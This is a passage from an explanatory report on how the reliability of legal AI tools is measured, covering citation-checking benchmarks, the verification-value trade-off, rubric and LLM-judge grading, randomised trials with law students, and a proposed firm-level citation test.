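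OpenAI's o1 averaged 6.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 averaged 6.0. The best model in the first version of the test, in October 2023, had scored 4.4. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision.

The questions are closer to a law firm's work than multiple-choice exam questions are, but the total score hides the errors that matter most in court, because an answer could earn seven out of ten with no marks for its citations. Fifty questions are also too few to measure rare errors. Even if a model had made no serious mistakes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes at 6%.

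Addleshaw Goddard, another British firm, tested a different task in *The RAG Report* (2024). It used retrieval-augmented generation to find information in commercial contracts, a task lawyers do before a company takeover. The firm raised average accuracy from 74% to 95% by improving the search and the instructions to the model. As with the legal research tools, accuracy depended a lot on the product built around the model.

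An accuracy of 95% may still be too low to skip human review, because 20 independent items would have a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. The task also differs from legal research because the system only has to search documents the lawyer has supplied. Both studies used models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

### What firms keep private

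Some organisations have no results to publish. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. He also cites a survey in which nearly half of law firm respondents reported having no AI policy and most had received no training in generative AI.

Official approval may not show that an AI tool suits a particular legal task. Williams notes that when the New York court system approves a tool for its staff, the approval means only that the tool is technologically safe. A law firm could likewise approve a product because it keeps clients' documents confidential, without knowing how often it misstates the law.

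Firms that run tests have reasons not to publish the results, including client confidentiality and embarrassment. A firm that audits its old filings and finds invented cases may prefer to correct them quietly. Butler Snow published its audit while asking a judge for leniency, and might have been less forthcoming about a bad result if no court had been involved. The public record therefore can't show how often such audits find errors.

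The most useful missing data are records of AI-assisted drafts before filing. For each draft, a firm could record the product and its version, the number of citations and the errors that reviewers corrected. These records would separate the tool's error rate from the lawyers' success in catching errors, which an audit of finished filings cannot do. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one citation in 2,000 is false, though, a firm would need about 6,000 independent citations with no errors, two and a half times as many as Morgan Lewis checked.

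## How well people and software catch the errors

Rules on AI in court mostly rely on a person checking its output before filing. Whether these rules work depends on how many errors people and software catch, and on whether checking takes more time than the AI saved.

### What the rules ask of lawyers and litigants

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied its existing rules of conduct to generative AI. As Williams summarises it, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They may draw on other people's expertise, and may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

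The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains Part 161, the state's AI policy, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Under the policy, lawyers and litigants may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it, because their duties are the same however they prepare a paper. Individual judges may also adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI to carefully review the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Under that rule, their signature certifies both that they did the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated. This certification is stronger than the one in federal Rule 11, which covers only what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry.

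The New York courts are stricter with their own staff than with self-represented litigants. Williams notes that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing under the courts' internal policy. Self-represented litigants can use a chatbot for both, but may have to certify the result.

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that these duties depend on evidence nobody has gathered. To decide how much to check, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for a few tools at single points in time. Without the rest of the evidence, institutions rely on procedures such as policies, training, checklists and sign-offs, or pass the problem on. One playbook tells legal aid organisations to work out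 their own error rates, and at least one judge has improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute. Procedures can also fail, as the reviews at Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell did.

This argument is strongest against the part of Opinion 512 that allows less checking, because without error rates nobody can tell when less checking is safe. It is weaker for fabricated citations, because a lawyer who looks up every citation does not need to know how often the tool invents them. Williams accepts that adequate tools exist for this task. New York's model rule requires little more than this check, since it covers fabricated material but not relevant cases that a filing omits.

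### Two rates that describe good checking

Researchers who study automation define "appropriate reliance" as accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams explains that measuring it requires knowing, for each tool and task, how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user catches wrong output.

Either rate can mislead on its own. Suppose a draft has 100 citations, five of them false. A lawyer who accepts them all makes the right decision 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. A lawyer who rejects them all catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool. A third lawyer might accept 90 of the 95 correct citations (about 95%) and catch four of the five false ones (80%). Both rates are good, but one false citation would still reach the court.

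The second rate depends heavily on the type of error. A fabricated citation appears in the text, so anyone with access to a good database can look it up. A misgrounded citation takes longer to check because the reviewer also has to read the source.

If a draft leaves out a controlling case, its argument can be wrong even if every citation is accurate. Nothing in the text shows the omission, so a reviewer can find the missing case only by redoing the research the tool was meant to do. Williams cites Gerald Lebovits, a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling appeals court decisions.

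### How many planted errors software finds

Liu and colleagues tested whether software could take over some of the checking. They collected 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 summaries of court holdings that language models had written for the study by Dahl and colleagues. They checked each summary on Westlaw, labeled 42 as correct, and used the rest as examples of misrepresentation. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

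The researchers tested five models on 390 of these 1,300 texts, with and without tools. With tools, the models worked as agents that could search the web, read opinions, keep notes and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They could take up to 30 steps per text. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of errors that each of three agents found.

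| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Combined one case's name with another's citation | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page within the right case | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Misquotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95% | 72% | 79% |
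| Misrepresented content | Altered the holding, or used a model's false summary | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| All errors | | 84% | 63% | 67% |
| Share of flagged passages that were wrong | | 41% | 76% | 17% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but most of the passages it flagged contained no error. The published percentages imply that it found 265 of 314 errors and raised about 385 false alarms. (Williams gives GPT-5's share of errors found as 83%, from an earlier version of the paper.) Claude Code found about 197 errors and raised about 60 false alarms. Without the ability to search, GPT-5 found only 58% of the errors.

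False alarms would be a bigger problem in real briefs, where errors are rarer. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. If a brief had 100 citations and one was false, then at the test's rates, a lawyer using the GPT-5 agent would have an 84% chance of seeing the false citation flagged, but would also have to look into nearly 40 false alarms. With Claude Code, the lawyer would have a 63% chance and about six false alarms. These are rough estimates, partly because they assume the test texts were typical of the whole dataset and because one citation can set off several alarms.

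Some of the mistakes came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test texts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, many of them to cases with only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini flagged 66% of these citations as false, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere or left the question open, and flagged 25%. Missing page numbers in free databases also help explain why every agent did badly at catching wrong page numbers.

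GPT-5 missed 49 errors. By the researchers' percentages, it missed 18 of them because it ran out of steps and 15 because of reliability problems, such as stopping before it had checked everything. A higher step limit would therefore help, but checking whole briefs could become expensive. GPT-5 took 15 steps on average for texts that typically contained two citations, and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

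The perfect scores for non-existent citations are probably too optimistic. A citation to a series of law reports that never existed is easy to recognise, but language models usually invent a case within a real series. The researchers also did not alter any citation that CourtListener lacked, so the agents were never tested on an invented case with a plausible Westlaw number. Such cases are hard for a free checker to catch because they look the same as real cases missing from the database.

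The agents also found mistakes that people had made. Liu and colleagues list 17 small errors in the original briefs, including a volume number of 216 instead of 276 and a party named "Pipe" instead of "Piper". The lawyers who filed the briefs had missed these errors, and presumably anyone who reviewed the briefs beforehand had too.

### Checking a claim with the right case in hand

Software does much better when it doesn't have to find the source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with the short explanations that lawyers often put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the search was unlawful)". They created 3,396 of these explanations from 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The decisions supported a quarter of the explanations, contradicted half and contained no basis for the rest. Seven models each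 received one explanation with the full decision and had to sort it into one of these three groups.

The models classified between 81% and 97% of the claims correctly. On average they rejected only 2.2% of the supported claims, a much lower rate of false alarms than the agents had in the study by Liu and colleagues. The models were given the right decision, which probably explains much of the difference, but the two tests also used different errors and mostly different models.

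The models had more trouble detecting unsupported claims than contradicted ones. On average, they accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of the claims for which it gave no basis. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the claims with no basis, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, accepted 4%. The hardest claims cited a relevant precedent that the decision never mentioned, and the models classified 72% of these correctly. They also had some trouble with claims that confused the majority's holding with a dissent, which matters because a dissent is not binding law.

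Demir and Canbaz examined the claims that almost every model got wrong and found that models often relied on outside legal knowledge instead of the text. One claim described an appeal as concerning a driver who left the scene of an accident. The decision gave only the number of the traffic law that makes this a crime, so the researchers classified the claim as having no basis in the text. Models often accepted it. A judge might well accept it too, so not every mistake on this test would do harm in a brief.

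The top score of 97% may be too high for another reason. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to extract real examples from briefs, and apparently to write the test claims, which could have made those claims easier for it to classify.

Only eight erroneous claims got past all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest using several models together. A lawyer could review every claim that at least one model rejects. This would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, wrongly flagging up to about 15% of the supported claims (7 × 2.2%). A majority vote would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

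Both benchmarks contain only errors of commission, so a program could score 100% on each and still fail to detect that a brief had left out the case that decides the matter.

### What law students report about their own checking

There is less evidence on how many errors people catch. John and colleagues, who tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, also surveyed 380 Indian law students about their experiences and habits. The survey did not give students any wrong answers to find, so it did not measure whether they know when legal AI is wrong, which is the question in the paper's title.

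Of the 380 students, 79% said they had come across an AI-generated citation to a fake case, and 42% said this had happened several times. About 53% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Most (82%) knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

Students who had come across fake citations several times rated how often they checked citations by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may teach students to check, but acknowledge that their survey cannot establish this. The difference could also arise because students who check more citations find more fakes. Some who reported never seeing a fake may have missed one. The sample was not random, and people tend to overstate good habits.

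The survey therefore cannot measure the share of wrong output that people catch, which is the second rate in appropriate reliance. Measuring it would require giving people drafts with known errors, as Liu and colleagues did with software, and counting how many errors they find.

### When checking erases the gain

Even a reviewer who catches every error may spend so long checking that the AI saves no time. *Caveat Lector* (2024) warned that having to verify every answer largely defeats the purpose of using a language model. Yuvaraj's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) developed this into a general argument about legal practice. He hypothesizes in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency will be met by a correspondingly greater effort to verify the output, so AI will often have negligible value for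 lawyers.

In a passage that Xira quotes, Yuvaraj defines net value as the efficiency gain offset by the cost of checking the output by hand. Some errors will get through, however, so a fuller sum also subtracts their expected cost:

V = S − C − e(1 − c)L

S is the time the tool saves, C is the time spent checking, e is the expected number of serious errors in the draft, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each error the reviewer misses. S, C and L are measured in hours of work, so L includes any sanction, legal fees and lost trust, converted to hours.

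Suppose AI saves a lawyer six hours on a brief with 30 citations, finding and reading each cited case takes 12 minutes, and a missed false citation does as much harm as losing 100 hours. Checking the citations then takes all six hours saved. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for a ChatGPT model, 1.23% per citation, the draft would contain 0.37 false citations on average. If the lawyer catches 95% of them, the expected loss from the rest is 0.37 × 0.05 × 100, or about 1.8 hours, which leaves the lawyer worse off than without AI.

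Suppose a lawyer uses AI to make an internal timeline from a client's documents. This saves four hours of work, and checking takes one hour because each entry links to the right page. The draft contains one serious error on average, and the lawyer catches 90% of such errors. Each missed error loses two hours, since a colleague will probably notice it later. The expected loss from missed errors is therefore 0.2 hours, which leaves a net gain of 2.8 hours.

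| | Brief, checked by hand | Internal timeline | Brief, checked with software | Same, with a less careful lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved (S) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Checking (C) | 6 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Net value (V), in hours | −1.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | −4.2 |

The times and costs are made up, but the contrast between the first two columns fits Law Journal Newsletters (2026), which describes checking as light work for low-stakes tasks and heavy work for core legal ones. The formula doesn't make the cost of checking rise to match the time saved, so the paradox is a claim about particular tasks and tools, not a general rule. Above the Law quotes Yuvaraj's broader conclusion that people grossly overestimate AI's net value to legal practice. That may be true, but establishing it would take measurements of real work.

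### Whether better tools change the sum

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, makes that objection and several others. It argues that Yuvaraj offers no data on how long checking takes, and that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and one another's drafts. It also argues that Yuvaraj's paper relies on dated studies and overlooks newer tools that retrieve sources and validate citations.

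The point about existing duties is partly right, because a careful lawyer reads the cases in a brief whoever found them. Only the extra checking should count against AI. But AI can create checking that was rarely necessary before. A commenter on Slaw points out that a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that a case doesn't exist, a problem that seldom arises with cases found in textbooks and citation indexes. The commenter also argues that much of the work is finding what the AI has left out, which a citation checker would not help with.

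The third column of the table shows how faster checks could help. Suppose software finds each cited case and displays the relevant passage, cutting the lawyer's reading time from 12 minutes per citation to five, for a total of 2.5 hours. At Claude Code's rate, the software would raise about two false alarms, which would add 0.3 hours at ten minutes each. The lawyer would then save 1.4 hours on the brief. At GPT-5's rate of about 11 false alarms, that saving would disappear again.

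The last column assumes that the lawyer trusts the software too much and that the share of errors caught drops from 95% to 80%. The expected time lost to missed errors quadruples to 7.4 hours, and the brief is worse than it was without the software. For high-stakes work, a checking tool can do harm even if it saves time and finds real errors. One sensible use is to have it fetch the sources and mark likely problems while the lawyer still reads every case.

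The formula also leaves out the burden on everyone except the person filing. Opponents, law clerks and judges have to do the checking that filers skip, as Avianca's lawyers and Judge Castel did in *Mata*. Liu and colleagues warn that cheaper drafting will probably give them more filings to check.

Lawyers with a good database can at least choose to check a tool's output. Williams lists their other options when checking is too burdensome: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts they can verify, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. Self-represented litigants often cannot afford a commercial database, where a single search can cost up to $100, according to Liu and colleagues. In a summary of their study, Liu and colleagues propose that courts give free access to all opinions, explain to self-represented litigants how to verify citations, and consider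 screening filings automatically. For now, a person would have to confirm each alarm, since even Claude Code was wrong on about a quarter of the passages it flagged.

Canada's legal profession runs CanLII, a free database of court decisions from across the country. One Canadian tribunal reasoned that verifying a case takes only a simple search there. But CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so open-source citation checkers cannot use it.

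## Tests that could predict fitness for legal work

Four kinds of evaluation come closer than a bar exam to showing how often a legal AI tool fails at a particular kind of work.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Standard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | The tool alone, on a lawyer's assignment | Criteria written by lawyers | Writing the criteria |
| Randomised trial | People with and without the tool | Blind marking | Participants' and markers' time |
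| Sampling | The tool on a firm's own documents | Lawyers' decisions about a random sample | Review time |
| Outcomes after release | Harm to clients and courts | Complaints and enforcement | People may suffer harm first |

Nobody appears to have checked whether legal AI tools' scores on any such test predict their error rates in later work. The case for these tests therefore rests on how closely they resemble that work.

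### Benchmarks built from lawyers' tasks

In May 2026, the legal AI company Harvey released one of the most demanding benchmarks. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task has its own list of marking criteria, with about 60 per task on average and more than 75,000 in total. Each agent tested gets a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant.

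In one task, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent must find the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. One criterion is whether the agent reports in the memo that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

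The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the deal's economics or surface after closing. On the bar exam, by contrast, a candidate can make up for a bad essay with good multiple-choice answers.

Current models meet nearly all the criteria but complete few of the tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results for 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. If each task had 60 criteria and failures were independent, it would have passed only about 10% of tasks (0.963⁶⁰), so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Under the same assumptions, a model would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of tasks.

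Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an error, when checked against the source documents, that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the highest score, at 20.8%. The table compares the five models that appear in both sets of results, using the highest setting that Artificial Analysis lists for each.

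| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came twelfth in the Vals AI ranking but second in the other ranking, which checks for hallucinations, probably in part because it hallucinated so rarely. The check can't be the only reason the results differ, since Claude Fable 5.2 hallucinated often and still scored higher in the ranking that includes it. The two organisations also used different software around the models and different LLM judges, and Vals AI warns against comparing the scores directly.

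A rubric alone can miss false statements in a memo, because it lists what the memo should contain and its writers cannot foresee everything a model might invent. Of the 15 highest-ranked entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria (96.0%) but also had the most material hallucinations, 1.68 per task.

Small differences between models mean little with only 120 tasks. The gap between Astra for Law and GPT-6.2 Astra is about seven tasks. All-pass marking also magnifies rubric mistakes, because one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey has removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set. These could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

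The benchmark also provides little evidence, as with the MPT, of whether a model can find the governing law, a step that matters greatly in court. Harvey supplies the documents for each task, and Vals AI ran the tests without internet access.

Once lawyers have written the criteria, testing another model is cheap. Gemini 4 Argon's 120 tasks cost about $1,270, or $10.55 each. Progress can still be hard to measure if the test changes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and that 13 of 28 models passed no tasks. The tasks and marking have changed since then, so these results cannot be compared directly with the December scores.

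Corporate lawyers wrote a third of the 480 tasks in the benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026). The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 25.9% of the legal tasks. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 1,100 tasks in finance and law, and found that models often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. In China, *PLawBench* (2026) tests consultation, case analysis and document drafting. *LexRubric* (2026) applies 12,337 criteria to 649 consultation and exam tasks, but warns that its scores cannot fully replace professional review.

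Grupen and colleagues support such benchmarks by analogy with coding, where benchmark scores jumped at about the time Harvey's engineers began to find coding agents useful. This is encouraging, but it is an informal observation from another field. A law firm would need to know whether a model that passes more of Harvey's tasks also makes fewer serious errors in the firm's own memos.

### Whether rubrics and LLM judges grade reliably

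A rubric may fail to separate good legal work from bad even when lawyers do the scoring. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some pieces with Harvey's rubrics and compared others in pairs, choosing the better one.

The rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908 for the paired comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Each task had only three levels to put in order, so these averages make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores and about 50% for guessing. The comparisons also took less than half as much time as the rubric scoring.

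This experiment is a good reason to test a rubric before trusting it, but it does not prove that rubrics are useless. The researchers created the quality differences by changing the model's instructions, and a rubric written to catch factual errors might miss a difference in judgment or style. The lawyers' time would have cost about $48,500 at the rates the researchers assumed, which helps explain why most benchmarks use LLM judges instead.

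LLM judges mark exam answers much more reliably than legal analysis. In the LegalScope study, Han and colleagues compared marks from a judge based on GPT-5.5 with marks from human reviewers. The correlation was 0.910 for individual exam answers but only 0.312 for individual case analyses, where the judge's marks explained about 10% of the variation in the lawyers' marks. An exam answer can be checked against a reference answer, whereas a case analysis can be right in several ways, and fluent writing can hide its errors.

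The correlation on cases rose to 0.703 when Han and colleagues averaged each model's marks, because some of the judge's errors cancelled out. An LLM judge may therefore help separate strong models from weak ones even if a firm cannot rely on it to assess a particular memo. The evidence on cases comes from only ten prompts and two lawyers, who did not always agree with each other.

An AI judge may also favour models from its own family. The GPT-5.5 judge gave GPT-5.5 High the highest average score for case analysis, 92.8 out of 100, but the lawyers gave it 77.9 and ranked eight models above it. The lawyers marked far fewer answers than the judge did, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism. Artificial Analysis averages the scores of three judges from different companies and reports minimal self-preference. This reduces one source of bias, but three judges can still overlook the same problems.

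On the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that the official committee had failed. Karp and colleagues traced most of the gap to GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions and logic. A model that marks the use of legal provisions too generously is a poor choice for grading a test of citations.

### Why law professors' preferences do not measure accuracy

Comparing answers in pairs avoids the need for a rubric. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Professors and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors then chose the answer they would rather give to a student, without knowing who had written either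 one.

The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's in 75.33% of comparisons. Every professor favoured AI overall, and Gemini beat all but one of them. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

Salinas and colleagues considered whether the AI answers won only because their style was more attractive. Longer answers won more often, but length, structure, clarity and similar features explained only part of the AI's advantage. The professors also agreed with one another more than a shared liking for AI-style answers would explain. These results suggest that the AI answers met a standard contracts professors share.

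The professors chose the answer they preferred without grading either for accuracy, so if both answers are wrong, one of them still wins. A full, clear answer with one false detail can also beat a short, correct one, especially if the reader doesn't notice the error. The warnings about harmful answers give some indirect evidence of accuracy, because experts would recognise many mistakes in their own subject, but the professors could flag only the problems they noticed.

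The researchers could have checked some answers against a known standard, since many of the questions asked about a case, a code provision or settled doctrine. Williams concludes that the method is suited to the study's educational purpose but not to evaluating reliability. The study is good evidence that AI can help explain contract law to students, but a law firm can't use it to estimate how many citations in an AI-written brief would be false.

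Like exam rankings, paired comparisons cannot show whether either tool is good enough to use.

### Trials with and without the tool

A randomised trial measures the work people produce with a tool, so its results reflect whether they catch errors. Researchers decide by chance who gets the tool, so differences in ability should mostly even out. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial of legal analysis, which gave GPT-4 to some law students. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

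In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026; working paper 2025) tested two newer tools with 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. For each assignment, the researchers randomly gave them Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model) or no AI, according to the trial's registration (Barry, 2024, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*).

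LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both Vincent AI and o1-preview improved quality in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose significantly in five. The significant gains ranged from 50% to 130% in the published article, while the working paper gives 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Productivity here means output per hour, so if quality stayed the same, gains of 50% and 130% would cut an hour's work to about 40 and 26 minutes.

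Students who used o1-preview submitted work with some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI submitted about as many as students without AI. This fits the evidence that retrieval reduces fabrication. But the trial was too small to rule out rare errors. If students submitted all six assignments and the researchers divided them evenly, each condition had only about 254 pieces of work. Even with no invented cases in that sample, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1.2% of documents.

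A newer trial tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. The researchers were Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students combined legal materials, applied the rules and then revised their analysis. About 100 students took part, and AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students who used AI early did better later even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, which also discusses risks in using AI for revision.

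These trials resemble practice more closely than a test of the model alone, because a person decides which of the model's output to keep. However, students may check more or less carefully than busy lawyers whose names go on a filing. The tools also age quickly. Schwarcz and colleagues' 2026 journal article tested products from 2024. A trial that counted serious errors in practising lawyers' finished work would be a better guide, though it would need many more documents to measure rare errors.

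### Sampling from a firm's own documents

Law firms already use sampling to test technology-assisted review (TAR) software. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of documents for those relevant to the case. TAR sorts the collection, and lawyers check a random sample of the results. American courts have accepted this for more than a decade.

Three rates describe how well the software worked:

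- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found.
- Precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant.
- Elusion is the share of the documents it discarded that are relevant.

Suppose the software selects 12,000 documents, of which 9,000 are relevant, and discards 100,000. Precision is 9,000/12,000, or 75%. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, so elusion is about 1%. The whole discard pile therefore contains about 1,000 relevant documents, and recall is

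9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

Chance could have put a few more or fewer relevant documents in the sample. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, which puts recall between about 85% and 94%. Software can have low elusion and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. If this software had found only 1,000 relevant documents instead of 9,000, the same elusion of 1% would mean that it had missed half of the relevant documents.

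Williams identifies three features of TAR that make this possible. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, lawyers can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Text from a language model differs on each point. Each generated document is unique, so there is no fixed set with stable right answers. Checking some outputs takes as much work as producing them again. The standard is not always a rate, because one fabricated citation in a brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents.

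Williams goes further and writes that statistical methods "do not apply" to generated documents. That claim is too strong for some errors, such as citations to cases that don't exist. A firm can define a set of drafts from one tool, count the citations and look up each one. Whether a case exists doesn't change and is fairly easy to check. The three objections are much stronger for omissions, because there is no list of the cases a draft left out from which to draw a sample.

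Sampling can therefore work if a firm breaks the job into parts and measures those with clear answers. Its great advantage over a public benchmark is that the documents resemble those the firm will use. But a small firm may lack the time, technical skill or enough documents to do it. Williams calls for ready-made testing software that such organisations could run on private data.

### What complaints and regulators can show

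All these tests are meant to predict outcomes after release, but regulators observe those outcomes imperfectly. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox that let companies offer legal services that ordinary rules would have prohibited, under supervision and with regular reporting. The supervisors have reported very few complaints of harm compared with the tens of thousands of services provided.

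A low complaint rate is some evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but it is not an error rate. Clients complain only if they notice a problem, blame the service and know where to complain. A client whose adviser missed a good argument may never find out. If one service in 100 harmed a client and one in 50 of those clients complained, the supervisors would receive one complaint per 5,000 services. The Utah figures are also weak evidence about language models because the sandbox opened two years before ChatGPT and includes services provided by people.

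The Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales approached the problem by limiting the task. In 2025 it authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. The system does not propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for such models. Clients must approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work.

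Authorisation allows the firm to operate but doesn't show that it gets good results. Still, the restriction on case law removes the main opportunity to invent precedents, whatever the model would score on a bar exam. The firm's later record would be especially informative if the firm published how many claims it handled, how many documents needed correction and how many clients lost money because of a mistake.

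In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of failing to test whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. It also alleged that the company had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 prohibits it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

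The complaint against DoNotPay was about missing tests and unsupported claims, so this case does not show how often the company's documents were wrong. It puts the burden of producing evidence on the vendor. That makes more sense than leaving each customer to discover the error rate, since a vendor can test a product once for everyone who uses it.

### A test for citing authority in a brief

A law firm that wants to use a research tool to draft legal arguments for federal civil briefs should test it on that task, because good results on summarising documents or reviewing contracts would not show that the tool cites authority well.

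The firm picks 150 closed cases at random and gives the tool the original case files without the briefs the firm filed. It also blocks the tool from finding those briefs online. The tool drafts one argument per case with about 20 citations, or about 3,000 citations in total. Nobody corrects the drafts before the test. The firm records the product version, instructions, court and length of each file, because results from short, simple cases may not hold for long ones.

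Before looking at any drafts, the firm sets a separate limit for each class of error.

| Error | What reviewers check | The tool passes if | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation or quotation | Every citation and quotation in 150 drafts | No draft contains one | Fewer than about 2% of drafts contain one |
| Misgrounded citation | Four random citations per draft, 600 in total | At most 10 do not support the point | Fewer than about 3% of citations are misgrounded |
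| Missing controlling authority | 30 random drafts, against new research | No draft omits one | Fewer than about 10% of drafts omit one |

These limits are choices, not legal standards. A firm might accept more errors in an internal memo and set stricter limits for an appeal brief. Keeping the classes separate prevents excellent writing or hundreds of correct citations from offsetting an invented case.

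Software can look up the citations, but a lawyer with a full commercial database should confirm every apparent fabrication. Another lawyer reads the 600 sampled sources, and a second reader independently checks 120 of them to measure how often reviewers disagree. For the 30 drafts in the last row, a lawyer who has not seen the draft researches the question from scratch. Where possible, the firm should mix in lawyers' own first drafts and hide who wrote each one, which would also give it a baseline from lawyers' work.

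| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Looking up 3,000 citations, at one minute each | 50 hours |
| Reading 600 sources, at 12 minutes each | 120 hours |
| Second reading of 120 sources | 24 hours |
| New research for 30 drafts, at six hours each | 180 hours |
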